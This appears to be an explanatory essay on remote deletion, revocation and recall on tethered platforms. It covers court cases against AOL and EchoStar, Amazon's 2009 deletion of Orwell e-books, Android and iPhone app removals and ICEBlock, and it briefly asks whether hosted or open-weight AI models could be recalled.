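# Remote deletion and revocation on tethered platforms, and whether AI models could be kept recallable

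## What makes a digital copy recallable

Remote deletion means that someone other than the holder removes or disables a file, program or device function over a network. Companies that sell e-books, phone apps, games and television recorders often have some form of this power, and so do companies that run AI models. The extent of this power depends mostly on whether a copy keeps working without the company that made it.

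An ordinary file, such as a photograph or a text document, opens on any machine with suitable software. Once a thousand people have it, deleting one copy leaves 999 that still work and can be copied again. To recall the file, someone would have to find every holder and persuade or force each of them to give it up. A tethered copy still depends on its maker after the sale. It may need a decryption key that the maker holds or a server that the maker runs, or it may sit on a device that installs whatever update the maker sends. A copy or device is tethered when it continues to depend technically on a party who can change, disable or delete it remotely.

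### Recall, withdrawal from sale and revocation

Suppose a shop sells a novel, *The Salt Orchard*, to 10,000 people as an encrypted e-book. Each time a customer opens it, the reading app must fetch a key from the shop's license server, a computer that grants permission to run a program or open a file. This is a form of digital rights management (DRM), which uses encryption and software to let content run only under the seller's conditions.

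Withdrawing the novel from sale means taking it off the shop's site. Nobody new can buy or download it, but the 10,000 buyers can go on reading. Revocation means declaring a key, certificate or license invalid, so that whatever depends on it stops working. Here the server would refuse the key, and the file would stay on each customer's device as unreadable data. Recall is the outcome in which copies already in users' hands, or in use, stop working or disappear. The shop could achieve this by revoking the key or by sending the app a command to delete the file.

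Revoking access does not always recall a book. If the app stores the key after the first reading, revocation takes effect only when the app checks in again, so the book stays readable on a tablet left in flight mode. If a customer has removed the encryption and saved a plain copy, the shop can no longer disable or delete that copy.

The same distinctions apply to AI models. A working model consists of its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and the code to run them. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partners, and users send requests over a network, so switching off the servers cuts off every user at once. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own machines. Downloaded weights are a very large but ordinary file that can be copied and shared like any other, as the weights of Meta's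 Llama model were in 2023.

### Zittrain's tethered appliances

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, gave an early, detailed account of how tethers affect the balance between users, sellers and governments. He calls the personal computer "generative" because outsiders can write new programs for it and owners can run them without asking the manufacturer. Phones, game consoles and digital video recorders were moving away from that design. They are appliances because they are easy to use and hard to tinker with, and tethered because the vendor can easily change them long after they are sold. A musician who regrets a track on a record can only put a new version on the next release, since copies already sold are out of reach. By contrast, the owner of a tethered device has something closer to a rental, even after paying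 the full price up front.

Zittrain distinguishes three ways of controlling what people do with tethered devices. One of them, preemption, builds the limit in before the sale. Owners of Microsoft's Zune music player could beam songs to one another, but a song sent this way would play only three times or within three days. The permission expired without anyone sending a command.

In specific injunction, Zittrain's second form, the vendor uses its link to a device to change the device after the sale, in response to a new event such as a court judgment. A court could require makers of video recorders to delete a defamatory broadcast from every machine that had recorded it, or to cut only the defamatory minute. Zittrain forecast that as e-book readers became popular, vendors would be able to make the same cuts in books. The next year, Amazon deleted whole novels by George Orwell from customers'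 Kindles.

Surveillance relies on the device reporting back to its maker. TiVo, which made video recorders, could tell that viewers had replayed Janet Jackson's "wardrobe malfunction" at the 2004 Super Bowl three times more often than any other moment of the broadcast. A vendor that knows from such reports which devices hold a file also knows where to send the command to recall it.

Recall may seem an improvement, at least where the law is good and the copy unlawful, and Zittrain takes the case for it seriously. If a court can recall copies after a trial, it has less reason to block publication before one. Judges often decide such disputes early, on the argument that further distribution would do irreversible harm. With recall available, they could let the work circulate until a final judgment. The same reasoning would apply to a company deciding whether to release a product whose dangers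 it cannot fully test in advance.

Zittrain's objections are about who uses the power and how well. A stronger ability to enforce rules also makes it easier to enforce mistaken ones. He cites a service, sponsored by the US government, that helped Iranians get around their government's internet filters. It blocked pornography by refusing any site with "ass" in its domain name, which also blocked usembassy.state.gov. That error was easy to correct, but the destruction of every copy of a text would not be. Censors once banned *Candide* and *Ulysses*, and later authorities lifted the bans. If the first censors had been able to erase every copy, later authorities would have had no text to reconsider, and readers would have had to rely on secondary sources even to understand the bans. Zittrain accepts that complete elimination would be ideal for some material, such as leaked medical records, images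 of child abuse and nuclear weapon designs.

This objection is strongest when a recall destroys the last copy. A vendor who disables copies but keeps a master can restore them if the recall turns out to be wrong, and a developer who takes a hosted model offline can do the same by keeping its weights. The loss is then temporary, although users still bear it until the recall is reversed.

The other objection, which applies even when no mistakes are made, is that a technology that makes enforcement easy for a court in a free society makes it equally easy for a government without independent courts, which need only put pressure on the vendor. Skype's partner in China, for instance, had agreed to censor words such as "Falun Gong" in the text messages of the Chinese version. Enforcement through a tether also takes only a handful of employees, whereas older kinds took many people, including police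 to carry out raids and landlords or employers to cooperate, any of whom could refuse, stall or leak.

Zittrain argues that people might keep their open PCs and still move what they do onto services run by others. He is answering David Post, who pointed out that 400 million open PCs remain just as open if people also buy 500 million locked-down recorders. Zittrain's example is Google Maps, which outside programmers could build websites on, using keys that Google issued and could revoke at any time for any reason. An application built on a hosted AI model is in much the same position. Even if the programmer owns the computer and wrote all the code on it, the application fails when the model's developer cancels the key or retires the model.

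### Two court orders

Zittrain drew on two American lawsuits in which judges ordered companies to reach into products that customers already had.

*PlayMedia v. AOL* concerned AMP, a small piece of software that decodes MP3 music files. America Online (AOL), then the dominant American internet provider, included AMP in version 6.0 of the program its subscribers used to go online. PlayMedia, AMP's owner, argued that AOL's license covered only a different music player, Winamp. In October 2001 the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, found that PlayMedia would probably win at trial. It barred AOL from letting any user complete an online session until a "live update" had removed AMP from that user's copy.

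The arguments over cost show how much a tether helps someone who wants copies back. AOL said that replacing the 4.2 million or so free discs of version 6.0 held by computer manufacturers would cost about $12.6 million, and that removing the program from computers onto which manufacturers had already loaded it would cost another $12 million to $15 million. It said that an update for the roughly 10 million subscribers already online would take three months' work and might destabilize their software. PlayMedia's expert had tested a script that replaced AMP with a newer decoder, and estimated that most people on dial-up connections would need 15 seconds to receive it. The judge noted that AOL had given no basis for its cost figures and thought its warnings exaggerated. *Judge Tells AOL to Drop Software*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that AOL planned to appeal and had already begun shipping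 a version 7.0 without AMP.

*TiVo v. EchoStar* was a much larger case and lasted seven years. TiVo sued the satellite television company EchoStar in 2004, alleging that the video recorders built into its receivers infringed a TiVo patent. A jury in Marshall, Texas, found for TiVo in April 2006. That August the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, in its *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2006), gave EchoStar thirty days to disable all recording to and playback from the hard disk in eight models of receiver, including those in customers' homes. The order exempted 192,708 units. TiVo (2008) explained in a letter to the judge that it had not asked for an injunction against those units because the jury had already awarded it lost profits on them.

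Courts had long ordered the seizure of infringing goods such as counterfeit watches, but usually from warehouses, not from buyers' homes. EchoStar's receivers, however, regularly contacted the company for new software. As Zittrain explains, EchoStar needed only to put an update on its central server that would disable the recorder in each receiver when it checked in.

EchoStar did not disable the recorders. An appeals court blocked the order almost at once, and the company said it was working on changes to recorders already in the field, as Satellite Today (2006) reported. A longer stay lasted from October 2006 to April 2008. When it ended, EchoStar revealed that it had used its link to the recorders to send them redesigned software, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Federal Circuit Alters Test for Contempt in Patent Cases* (2011). EchoStar argued that the recorders no longer infringed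 the patent and so did not need to be disabled.

The trial judge disagreed. In June 2009 he held EchoStar in contempt and again gave it thirty days to switch off recording in all but 192,708 of more than four million recorders, according to Next TV's *TiVo Gets Big Win in Dish Patent Dispute*. Satellite Today (2009) reported that the appeals court stayed that order too. On April 20, 2011, the full Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, voted seven to five to uphold the finding that EchoStar was in contempt for failing to disable recording. It also upheld $90 million in sanctions. According to Perkins Coie, the majority read the order as covering all recording in the named models, whatever software they ran, and held that EchoStar should have challenged the wording in its first appeal. The dissenters thought EchoStar had reasonably read the order as covering only the infringing software.

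In a statement carried by Digital Media Wire, EchoStar and its sister company Dish Network, which ran the television service, said that the ruling covered only certain older recorders and that they had already upgraded many of the affected customers. The parties settled twelve days after the ruling. Dish and EchoStar agreed to pay TiVo $500 million, TiVo licensed the patent to them, and the parties agreed to dissolve all the injunctions, according to the three companies' joint statement (EchoStar, 2011). Courthouse News reported that EchoStar "never disabled the DVRs".

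The case supports Zittrain on the technology, since a judge in Texas ordered EchoStar to disable millions of machines in people's homes and the company could have done it. It also complicates his worry that tethers remove the people who might resist an order. EchoStar was the only party that had to act, and it had a strong financial reason not to. It had told the appeals court that losing half of its customers with recorders would cut its revenue by nearly $90 million a month. The company resisted for almost five years, and much of its defense was software that it delivered through the tether.

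### Four conditions for a recall

These cases and Zittrain's account yield four conditions for a recall. A recall that meets all four should reach nearly every copy, but if any condition fails, some or all copies will keep working.

1. **Each working copy depends on the recaller.** The recaller is whoever is trying to make the copies stop, or a company acting on that party's behalf. Dependence has to hold for every copy that works, including backups and copies of copies. One plain file of *The Salt Orchard* is enough to start a new chain that the shop does not control.

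2. **The recaller can reach the copy, or let its permission lapse.** The order against AOL took effect when a subscriber went online, so it could do nothing about a computer that never connected again, or about a disc in a drawer. A permission that expires by itself, like the three days of a Zune song, closes that gap, because silence then works against the holder. The price is that honest users who lose their connection may also lose the product.

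3. **The holder cannot cut the dependence.** EchoStar built its receivers so that the company wrote the software and the customer did not. AOL's program ran on ordinary PCs, where a determined subscriber could have copied the decoder to another folder before logging on. Few people would have bothered for the sake of an MP3 decoder that AOL could replace with another. The incentive is much greater when the copy is valuable and has no substitute, and it takes only one skilled person to make an untethered version for everyone else.

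4. **Someone has the authority and the will to act.** These can sit with different parties. In Texas the judge had the authority, and EchoStar had the server and four million reasons to leave it alone. A company may also be willing to recall a product and find that its contracts or the law forbid it. Timing matters as well, since a recall that arrives after five years of appeals may find that most of the devices have already gone out of use.

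## Amazon's deletion of Orwell's books from Kindles in 2009

In July 2009, a year after Zittrain's forecast about e-books, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* that customers had bought and downloaded to their Kindles, the e-readers Amazon had sold since 2007. Kindle owners bought books from Amazon's online Kindle Store and usually received them over a built-in cellular connection called Whispernet.

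The deleted editions came from a publisher called MobileReference, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Amazon said a third party without the rights had added the books through the store's self-service publishing platform, as reported in Associated Press' *Amazon.com CEO apologizes for Orwell incident* (2009). When the rights holder complained, Amazon removed the books from its systems and from customers' devices, and refunded the price. It deleted them from fewer than 2,000 Kindles, according to settlement documents cited in AFP's *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009).

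Two of the customers sued Amazon two weeks later, and their complaint, *Gawronski et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (Gawronski and Bruguier, 2009), reproduced its emails. Antoine Bruguier, who lived in California, had bought *1984* in April for $3.20. On the afternoon of July 16, Amazon wrote to confirm a refund he had not requested. Shortly before midnight it wrote again about an unspecified "problem" with the book, which it would remove from his Kindle "upon the activation of the wireless". Bruguier answered that he liked the book and wanted to keep it, and customer service replied that it could do nothing more. Amazon did not tell him until the evening of July 17 that it had lacked the rights to sell the book. He asked for an edition that Amazon did have the right to sell, and got a form letter.

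The Associated Press reported that customer service had meanwhile implied to other buyers that the publisher had chosen to remove the books. Today, if a publisher changed its mind, the book would normally only be withdrawn from sale. Amazon's self-publishing terms (Amazon, 2024) allow it to keep copies of a withdrawn e-book so that past buyers can still read it or download it again.

Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old high school student in Michigan, had bought *1984* for 99 cents in early June for a summer assignment. On July 20, after reading about the deletions online, he switched on his Kindle. The book opened at the page where he had stopped, then disappeared within moments. His notes survived in a separate file, but they no longer pointed to any text. The complaint gives the example of a note reading "remember this paragraph for your thesis".

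### How Amazon reached the copies

Amazon's sales records showed which accounts had bought the books, and the wireless service that delivered purchases to customers' Kindles could also deliver an instruction to delete them. Gawronski and Bruguier alleged that Amazon sent such an instruction and also removed the books from the Kindle app on iPhones. Amazon had taken the books off its own servers too, so customers could not download them again.

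The legal scholar Van Tassel (2011), in *Remote Deletion Technology, License Agreements, and the Distribution of Copyrighted Works*, described the recall as "instantaneous and complete". The complaint contradicts "instantaneous" and casts doubt on "complete". Gawronski's copy was still on his Kindle four days after Amazon began deleting, most likely because the device had not connected in the meantime. According to Amazon, a book could be removed only once the owner turned on the wireless, so a Kindle that stayed offline would have kept it. The figure of fewer than 2,000 covers only the Kindles from which Amazon deleted books, so it doesn't show how many copies remained.

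The command also could not delete a copy that a customer had saved to a computer. But if the copy still had its DRM, it would open only on a device or app that Amazon authorized, and that device or app might then receive the same command. In a later post on the lawsuit, EFF argued that Gawronski could have protected both his book and his notes with a backup if Amazon had sold its books without DRM.

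Van Tassel compares the deletion with two attempts to recall printed books. In 2007 Cambridge University Press settled a British libel suit over *Alms for Jihad*, a book about the financing of terrorism. It agreed to destroy unsold copies and to ask libraries around the world to take the book off their shelves. The American Library Association said American libraries had no legal duty to comply. In 2010 the Pentagon arranged to buy and destroy the whole first printing, about 10,000 copies, of *Operation Dark Heart*, a former intelligence officer's memoir of Afghanistan. Several dozen copies had already reached the press, and some sold for hundreds or thousands of dollars.

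A Kindle owner who did nothing lost *1984* the next time the device connected. To keep it, the owner had to learn of the deletion in time, understand how it worked and leave the wireless off. Gawronski lost his copy even though he had read about the deletions. With printed books, librarians could keep *Alms for Jihad* by ignoring the request, and the Pentagon did not try to buy back the copies of *Operation Dark Heart* already distributed.

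### The apology and the lawsuit

Amazon spokesman Drew Herdener soon said the company was changing its systems so that it would not remove books from customers' devices "in these circumstances", CBC News (2009) reported on July 19. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, then apologized on the company's Kindle forum, calling its handling of the matter "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles".

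Sources disagree about the date of the apology. The Associated Press, writing on July 24, dated it to Thursday, July 23, as does Van Tassel's citation of the post. InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000* gives June 23, which cannot be right because Amazon had not yet deleted the books. eWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Suit, but Will Other Issues Follow?* (2009) mentions a second, similar message from Bezos on July 25, which may explain why some accounts give that date.

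In early September Amazon offered affected customers either the book back or $30 as a check or gift card. According to eWeek, those who chose the book would also get their notes back in place. Kellogg reported in *Amazon to pay $150,000 over Kindle eating Orwell* that Gawronski received a $30 gift certificate, about thirty times what he had paid. Amazon could undo the recall because it could supply the book again and reconnect the notes.

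Gawronski and Bruguier had sued in federal court in Seattle on July 30, hoping to represent everyone in the United States who had owned a Kindle. They argued mainly from Amazon's license agreement, which gave customers the right to keep a "permanent copy" of each purchase and to view it an unlimited number of times. They asked the court to declare that the deletion violated this agreement, and also sued for breach of contract. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, they claimed that the deletion command was unauthorized damage to a customer's computer. They also brought two older property claims, trespass to chattels and conversion, accusing Amazon of interfering with or taking customers' belongings. Finally, they claimed that Amazon had deceived buyers in violation of Washington State's consumer protection law.

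The plaintiffs argued that a refund was not enough because replacing the book would cost more than they had paid. The Kindle edition of *1984* on sale at the end of July cost $9.99. They also argued that every Kindle was worth less because Amazon could access it remotely, even if it had never held a deleted book. The complaint repeated reports that Amazon had deleted some copies of books by J.K. Rowling and Ayn Rand earlier in 2009.

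Amazon had some basis for a defense, because the agreement that promised a permanent copy also described the content as "licensed". That word mattered because, as Van Tassel explains, deleting copies that customers owned would probably be unlawful interference with their property. He thinks a court that looked mainly at the formal terms would probably have found a license, though the agreement contradicted itself.

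Copyright law did not require Amazon to take the books back. EFF pointed out that any infringement had happened when the books were sold, and that customers did not infringe by reading them. Van Tassel adds that American courts can order the seizure of infringing copies, but that one court had refused to order it against innocent buyers. Amazon therefore took back copies that a court might well have refused to seize from its customers. Some courts have, however, ordered infringing sellers to make reasonable efforts to recover copies from buyers. A seller of printed books might do this by writing to buyers, but Amazon could delete the copies itself.

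Van Tassel also gives the case for letting Amazon keep the power to delete books it has sold. A store that lets anyone publish will sometimes sell books it should not, and being able to take them back limits its liability. Without that protection, Amazon might never have opened its store to self-published authors. He suggests that this reasoning best supports a limited right to correct errors, for example within thirty days of a sale. Such a rule would not have let Amazon delete either plaintiff's copy, since both had bought the book more than thirty days earlier.

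### The settlement's four exceptions

The court never ruled on these arguments. The parties filed a settlement on September 25, 2009, in which Amazon agreed to pay $150,000 to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The lead firm promised to donate its share to charity. iTWire reported that the plaintiffs still believed they had a case, but that Amazon's offer of the book or $30 had made it harder to bring a class action and they were unlikely to win much more.

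Amazon also promised not to remotely delete or modify works on devices bought and used in the United States, with four exceptions. The wording appears in TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'*.

Amazon may delete a book if the user agrees. This would cover a customer who asks Amazon to clear a book from a lost Kindle. It could cover much more if accepting new terms of use counted as agreement, since few people read such terms.

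Under the settlement, Amazon may delete a book if the customer asks for a refund or does not pay, for instance because a bank declines the card. The refund request has to come from the customer. In July 2009, Amazon issued refunds that nobody had requested and then removed the books.

SlashGear's *Amazon 1984 ebook case settled* noted that if the Orwell case happened again, the rights holder would need a court order before Amazon could delete the books. This would protect readers, because a judge could consider whether deletion was justified. But Engadget's *Amazon clarifies Kindle book-deletion policy, can still delete books* (2009) objected that the exception for such orders still allowed the same thing to happen again. The exception also covers orders from regulators, so a government might not need to go to court at all.

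The settlement lets Amazon delete a book when this is "reasonably necessary" to protect the customer, device or network, for example from harmful code hidden in the book. In practice, Amazon would make that judgment itself, probably in a hurry, and a customer could challenge it only after the book had been deleted.

eWeek reported that the promise excluded software, blogs and anything a publisher means to replace with newer versions. In the *Order of Dismissal*, Judge Coughenour (2009) noted that the plaintiffs had never asked the court to certify a class and that the settlement did not purport to bind anyone except the named parties. Amazon was a named party and so was bound by the promise, but it is unclear whether any Kindle owner other than Gawronski or Bruguier could have enforced it.

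EFF had called for Amazon to disable the deletion feature permanently. The complaint quoted the journalist Farhad Manjoo, who made the same demand and argued that a government could not then force Amazon to delete books. The settlement restricted when Amazon would use the feature but left it in place.

### Kindle access since the settlement

Amazon's terms have become less generous since 2009. The *Kindle Store Terms of Use* (2026), last updated on October 21, no longer include the "permanent copy" and describe books as "licensed, not sold". They also omit the promise Amazon made in the settlement. They allow Amazon to end a customer's right to use the service at any time and revoke access without a refund. Amazon may also discontinue the whole service, as Microsoft did with its e-book store in 2019.

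It has also become harder to keep a copy that Amazon can't delete. Until February 26, 2025, customers could download their purchases to a computer using "Download & Transfer via USB". Amazon then removed that option, as Windows Central's *Amazon's Kindle download deadline just passed* (2025) reported, but continued to deliver books to Kindles over Wi-Fi. The repair-guide publisher iFixit (2026) reports that Amazon also updated newer Kindles to stop owners from copying books off them by cable. Files saved before the deadline are unaffected. To make an independent copy of a later purchase, a customer has to get past both the blocked download and the DRM.

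On May 20, 2026, Amazon ended store access for Kindles released in 2012 or earlier. Turner's *Amazon no longer supporting older Kindle models*, written for the British consumer group Which?, cites a BBC estimate that the change affected up to two million devices. Owners can still read the books already on these devices and add files by cable, but can no longer buy or download books on them. A factory reset makes the device unusable, and logging out, according to iFixit, cuts it off from the owner's library.

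Amazon might still be able to delete books from these Kindles after they lose access to the store, because a device that joins a Wi-Fi network might still receive commands. Amazon's announcement, as reported, left this unclear. The oldest models had only a cellular connection, so Amazon has no wireless route to them where the 3G networks they used have closed. Owners of other models can get the same protection by keeping Wi-Fi off. In either case, the books last only as long as the device unless the owner has another copy.

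In a later incident that people often describe as a remote deletion, Amazon probably revoked a customer's access to her books without deleting any files. In October 2012 Linn Nygaard, an IT consultant in Norway, lost access to her Amazon account after asking for a replacement for a broken Kindle. The Daily Dot's *Amazon restores Kindle user's mysteriously-deleted account, still no explanation* reported that Amazon had closed the account and wiped the Kindle, and that she regained her account and books a few days later. But a commenter in a MetaFilter discussion, *Outlawed by Amazon DRM* (2012), cited a Twitter message saying that the Kindle was broken and nobody had wiped it. If so, she could not read the copies on it, and the locked account kept her from downloading them to another Kindle. Amazon's 2009 promise would not have helped her in either case, because it applied only to devices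 bought and used in the United States.

### How much the case proves

The Orwell deletion shows that a company can remove files from many people's devices without their cooperation. But the circumstances made this unusually easy for Amazon. Bruguier's copy was less than three months old and Gawronski's about six weeks old, so copies had had little time to spread to other machines. The books had cost a few dollars at most, and Amazon refunded the money. Anyone who still wanted to read *1984* could buy it in a bookshop or get the authorized Kindle edition. So hardly anyone had a reason to break the DRM or leave a Kindle offline to keep that file.

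Surprise also helped the recall succeed. Bruguier received his first clear notice after 11 p.m. on the day the deletions began. If Amazon had announced the recall a week earlier, owners could have turned off the wireless or copied their files. Owners usually get such a warning when a recall has to go through a court, as they did during the years of litigation between TiVo and EchoStar.

The recall was small but expensive for Amazon. If two thousand customers had taken the $30, Amazon would have paid them $60,000, on top of the $150,000 for the lawyers, over books that had probably brought in no more than several thousand dollars. The bad publicity probably mattered more to the company than either sum. Van Tassel sees Amazon's retreat as evidence that customers can discipline a seller, but only if they can buy elsewhere. He therefore proposes that courts uphold a seller's contractual right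 to delete a work only when people can also get a permanent copy of it. *1984* would pass that test because many printed copies exist, but a novel sold only for the Kindle would fail.

His test would allow deletion where it harms readers least, which is also where they have the least reason to resist. The weights of an advanced AI model would be much harder to recall from customers' machines. A company whose business depended on them, and that could not buy an equivalent elsewhere, would have a strong reason to make an independent copy as soon as the weights arrived.

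## Removing apps from phones: Google's remote deletions and Apple's revoked certificates

Apple and Google run the stores from which most people get their phone apps, and both keep some control over an app after someone has installed it. When either company "removes" an app, it may be doing any of three things. It may withdraw the app from the store, which leaves installed copies working. It may delete the app from people's phones, much as Amazon deleted the Orwell novels. Or it may revoke the certificate that a phone checks before starting the app, which leaves the icon on the screen but stops the app from opening.

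These certificates are part of code signing. A developer uses a secret key, which is a very long number, to compute a signature from the app's code. A phone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the code. A valid signature proves that the app came from whoever holds the secret key, but doesn't identify the holder. A certificate does, and on an iPhone it is a statement, signed by Apple, that the key belongs to a particular developer. If Apple revokes the certificate, phones that have received notice of the revocation refuse to run the apps that depend on it.

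Android developers make their own certificates, and Android uses them mainly to check that an update comes from the same developer as the original app. Google therefore had no certificate of its own to revoke when it wanted to stop an Android app, and deleted the app instead.

### Google's first remote deletion

In June 2010 the security researcher Jon Oberheide put two free apps in Android Market, as Google's app store was then called. One, RootStrap, regularly contacted his server for new code to run. The other was the same program disguised as a preview of a *Twilight* film. An attacker could give away an app like this, wait for someone to discover a flaw in Android, and send every copy code to exploit it before phone companies distributed a fix. Oberheide never sent either app anything harmful.

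Google asked Oberheide to withdraw the apps, and he did. Later that day his phone notified him that Google had removed them. In *Remote Kill and Install on Google Android* (2010), he explained how the command had arrived. An Android phone kept a constant connection to Google's servers, restoring it whenever the phone changed networks. When a user tapped "Install" in the store, Google's server sent an installation command over this connection, and the phone downloaded the app. Deletion commands traveled the same way, so Google could remove apps from any phone that was online, whether or not its owner opened the store.

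Oberheide supported Google's power to delete apps remotely. He worried more about its power to install them, because someone who broke into the connection, or into Google's servers, could use it to put malicious apps on people's phones.

Pell's *Google remotely wipes apps off Android phones* reports that a Google spokesman said the company had removed the two apps from several hundred phones and had never used the feature before. That number is probably too high. LinuxSecurity's version of the same article gives Oberheide's count of about 50 downloads of RootStrap and 250 to 350 of the *Twilight* app. Rich Cannings, who led Android security at Google, wrote that most users had uninstalled the apps soon after downloading them. If so, fewer than 200 copies were left to delete.

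In the same post, *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature* (Cannings, 2010), he described the feature as a way to act quickly in an emergency, when a malicious app threatens users. But he also wrote that Oberheide had not designed these apps for malicious use and that they had no permission to access private data. Google deleted the remaining copies "to complete the cleanup". This first use of the feature was not in an emergency, though Google had some reason for caution, since each copy could still have fetched new code.

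### DroidDream

The emergency came nine months later, on the evening of March 1, 2011, when Google learned that Android Market contained apps carrying malware known as DroidDream, some of them pirated copies of legitimate apps. Google removed the infected apps from the store within minutes and began deleting them from phones on March 5. Boulton (2011), in *Google Remotely Wipes Malware From Android Handsets*, put the number of apps at 58.

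A Google spokesman said in LinuxInsider's *Google Remote-Detonates Dirty Apps, Promises to Do Better* that about 260,000 people had downloaded one of the malicious apps. He did not know how many had opened the app, and the attack started only if they did. SC Magazine's *Google remotely killing Android malware* gave the same figure, but attributed it to other reports and said Google would not give a number publicly.

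Android runs each app in a "sandbox" that keeps it away from other apps' data and from the system itself. DroidDream used known flaws in Android to get out of the sandbox once a user opened an infected app. It then installed a second app as part of the system, where the user could not see it or uninstall it without special permission. The security firm Lookout, quoted in AFP's *Google purges tainted apps from Android phones* (2011), warned that DroidDream could then silently install any other app. Deleting only the apps that people had chosen to download would have left the hidden one on the phone.

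Google therefore also sent affected phones a program called Android Market Security Tool March 2011, which undid the changes DroidDream had made. Deletion alone would have been much less useful. Google installed the program without asking the phones' owners, using the same power that had worried Oberheide. In *An Update on Android Market Security*, Cannings (2011) told owners that they did not need to do anything.

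The tool cleaned up infected phones, but Cannings wrote that Google was still working with its partners to fix the underlying flaws. Although Android 2.2.2 already included a fix, *Google to throw the kill switch on malicious apps* (Weintraub, 2011) reported that almost no phones were protected, because phone makers and carriers had little incentive to send out updates after a sale. Another app that exploited the same flaws could presumably have infected a phone that Google had just cleaned. Google later removed 26 more apps with related malware from its store, according to eWeek's *Google Removes 26 Apps with DroidDream Light Malware from Android Market*.

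Deleting the apps also could not bring back information that had already left the phone. Google believed the attackers had collected only codes identifying each phone and its version of Android, but said they could have accessed other data. Anything they had taken was now on a server Google did not control. Randy Abrams of the security company ESET told LinuxInsider that a kill switch could not undo what malware had already done, and criticized Google for giving the malware so much time. Four days passed between the discovery and the first deletions.

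### Apple's revocation of Facebook's and Google's certificates

Apple's Enterprise Developer Program lets a company put its own apps on employees' iPhones without going through the App Store, using a certificate issued by Apple. In January 2019 the news site TechCrunch revealed that Facebook had used the program to distribute an app called Research to the public. Facebook paid people aged 13 to 35 about $20 a month to install the app, which collected data such as their web browsing. ITPro's *Apple strips Facebook of enterprise certificates after 'Research' app furore* reported that Google had distributed a similar app, Screenwise Meter, in the same way.

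Apple revoked Facebook's certificate, and on January 30 Facebook employees found that their internal iPhone apps had stopped working, according to TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook's Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations*. These included apps for checking transport, testing unreleased software and ordering lunch. Apple revoked Google's certificate the next day.

According to *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook* (Meyer, 2019), neither Google nor Facebook was still offering its research app by then. Apple and Facebook disagreed about which of them had stopped Facebook Research. Revoking Facebook's certificate could still disable copies already on people's iPhones, but it had no effect on the Android version, which kept working.

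Apple's revocation stopped the lunch app because all of Facebook's internal apps depended on the same certificate, which covered the company as a whole. Google's deletion command, by contrast, targeted a particular app. If several disc players share a key, revoking it similarly affects all of their owners. Innocent users can also lose access when no certificate is involved, as everyone using Claude Fable 5 did when a US order led to its shutdown in June 2026.

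The revocation's wide effect may have helped Apple, because thousands of Facebook's engineers relied on internal apps to test their work, which gave Facebook a strong reason to settle quickly. Late on January 31, both Facebook and Google confirmed that Apple was restoring their certificates. A commenter on the TidBITS article wrote that Facebook had received a new certificate. If that is right, Facebook would have had to sign its internal apps again, and any copies of Research signed under the old certificate would have stayed disabled.

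Apple can apparently also delete apps from iPhones. Weintraub listed it among the companies with a remote kill switch, and Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, had confirmed in 2008 that the iPhone had one. There seems to be no well-documented case of Apple using it to delete an installed App Store app. A commenter on Cannings's DroidDream post claimed that the iPhone's switch had been used, but gave no example.

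### ICEBlock's removal from the App Store

Apple removed ICEBlock from the App Store in October 2025 but left the copies already on people's phones alone. Joshua Aaron, a programmer in Texas, had released the iPhone app that April. Users marked places where they had seen Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents, and the app alerted other users within five miles. It had more than a million users.

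On October 2, Attorney General Pam Bondi said her office had demanded that Apple remove the app, and Apple removed it the same day. Aaron and his company, All U Chart, sued Bondi and other officials. Their *Amended Complaint* (2026) quotes an email in which Apple told Aaron that existing users "will continue to have access to it on their devices". If they deleted the app, they would not be able to download it again or restore it from a backup.

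Installed copies of ICEBlock kept working after Apple removed the app from its store. Aaron confirmed this to Combs (2025) in mid-October in *ICEBlock developer 'on the case' after Apple removes app from store* and warned users not to delete the app or reset their phones. In late January, Calvert (2026) wrote in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi* that the app still worked for people who had installed it.

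The number of copies was shrinking, however. The *Amended Complaint*, filed in March 2026, alleges that many users, including Aaron, had lost the app when they replaced their iPhones. He could no longer release new features or security fixes. ICEBlock also depends on its users to report what they see, so each lost copy makes the remaining ones a little less useful. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, predicted that the removal would eventually kill the service, because it had no website or Android version. Removing an app from the store can therefore have nearly the same effect as a recall over several years, even if the company deletes nothing from users' phones.

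### Installing apps from elsewhere

Developers can avoid this if users can install apps from outside the official store, often called sideloading. Apple does not allow sideloading on iPhones in the United States, but it allows a limited form in the European Union, where the law requires it. Some owners "jailbreak" their iPhones to remove Apple's restrictions. According to the *Amended Complaint*, jailbreaking works only on certain older iPhones, makes them less secure and can stop banking apps from running.

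Developers can also bypass the store with a website. In 2019 Apple removed HKmap Live, an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police, but Tsai notes that people could still add its website to an iPhone's home screen. StopICE.net works through a website and text messages, and its founder said it had more than 500,000 subscribers the day after Apple removed ICEBlock.

Google's store matters a great deal even though Android has long allowed users to install apps from other sources. Aaron had been developing an Android version of ICEBlock, but gave up after Google removed similar apps from its store. He explained in his complaint that he did not want to waste resources on an app that Google would not accept. He could have offered it on a website, so he evidently thought that too few people would find it there or bother to install it.

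Google's developer verification rules narrow that route. Under a plan Google announced in August 2025, Android phones certified by Google would install an app only if its developer had registered with the company and proved their identity, even if the app came from a website or another store. Google planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and expand to other countries from 2027. After developers objected, it said that experienced users would still be able to install unregistered apps once they had gone through additional warnings.

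These rules leave sideloading open to developers willing to identify themselves. They also give Google a new way to stop an app from spreading outside its store, since it could refuse or cancel the developer's registration. That would be withdrawal on a larger scale, but it would not in itself disable copies already on phones, because the requirement applies when someone installs an app.

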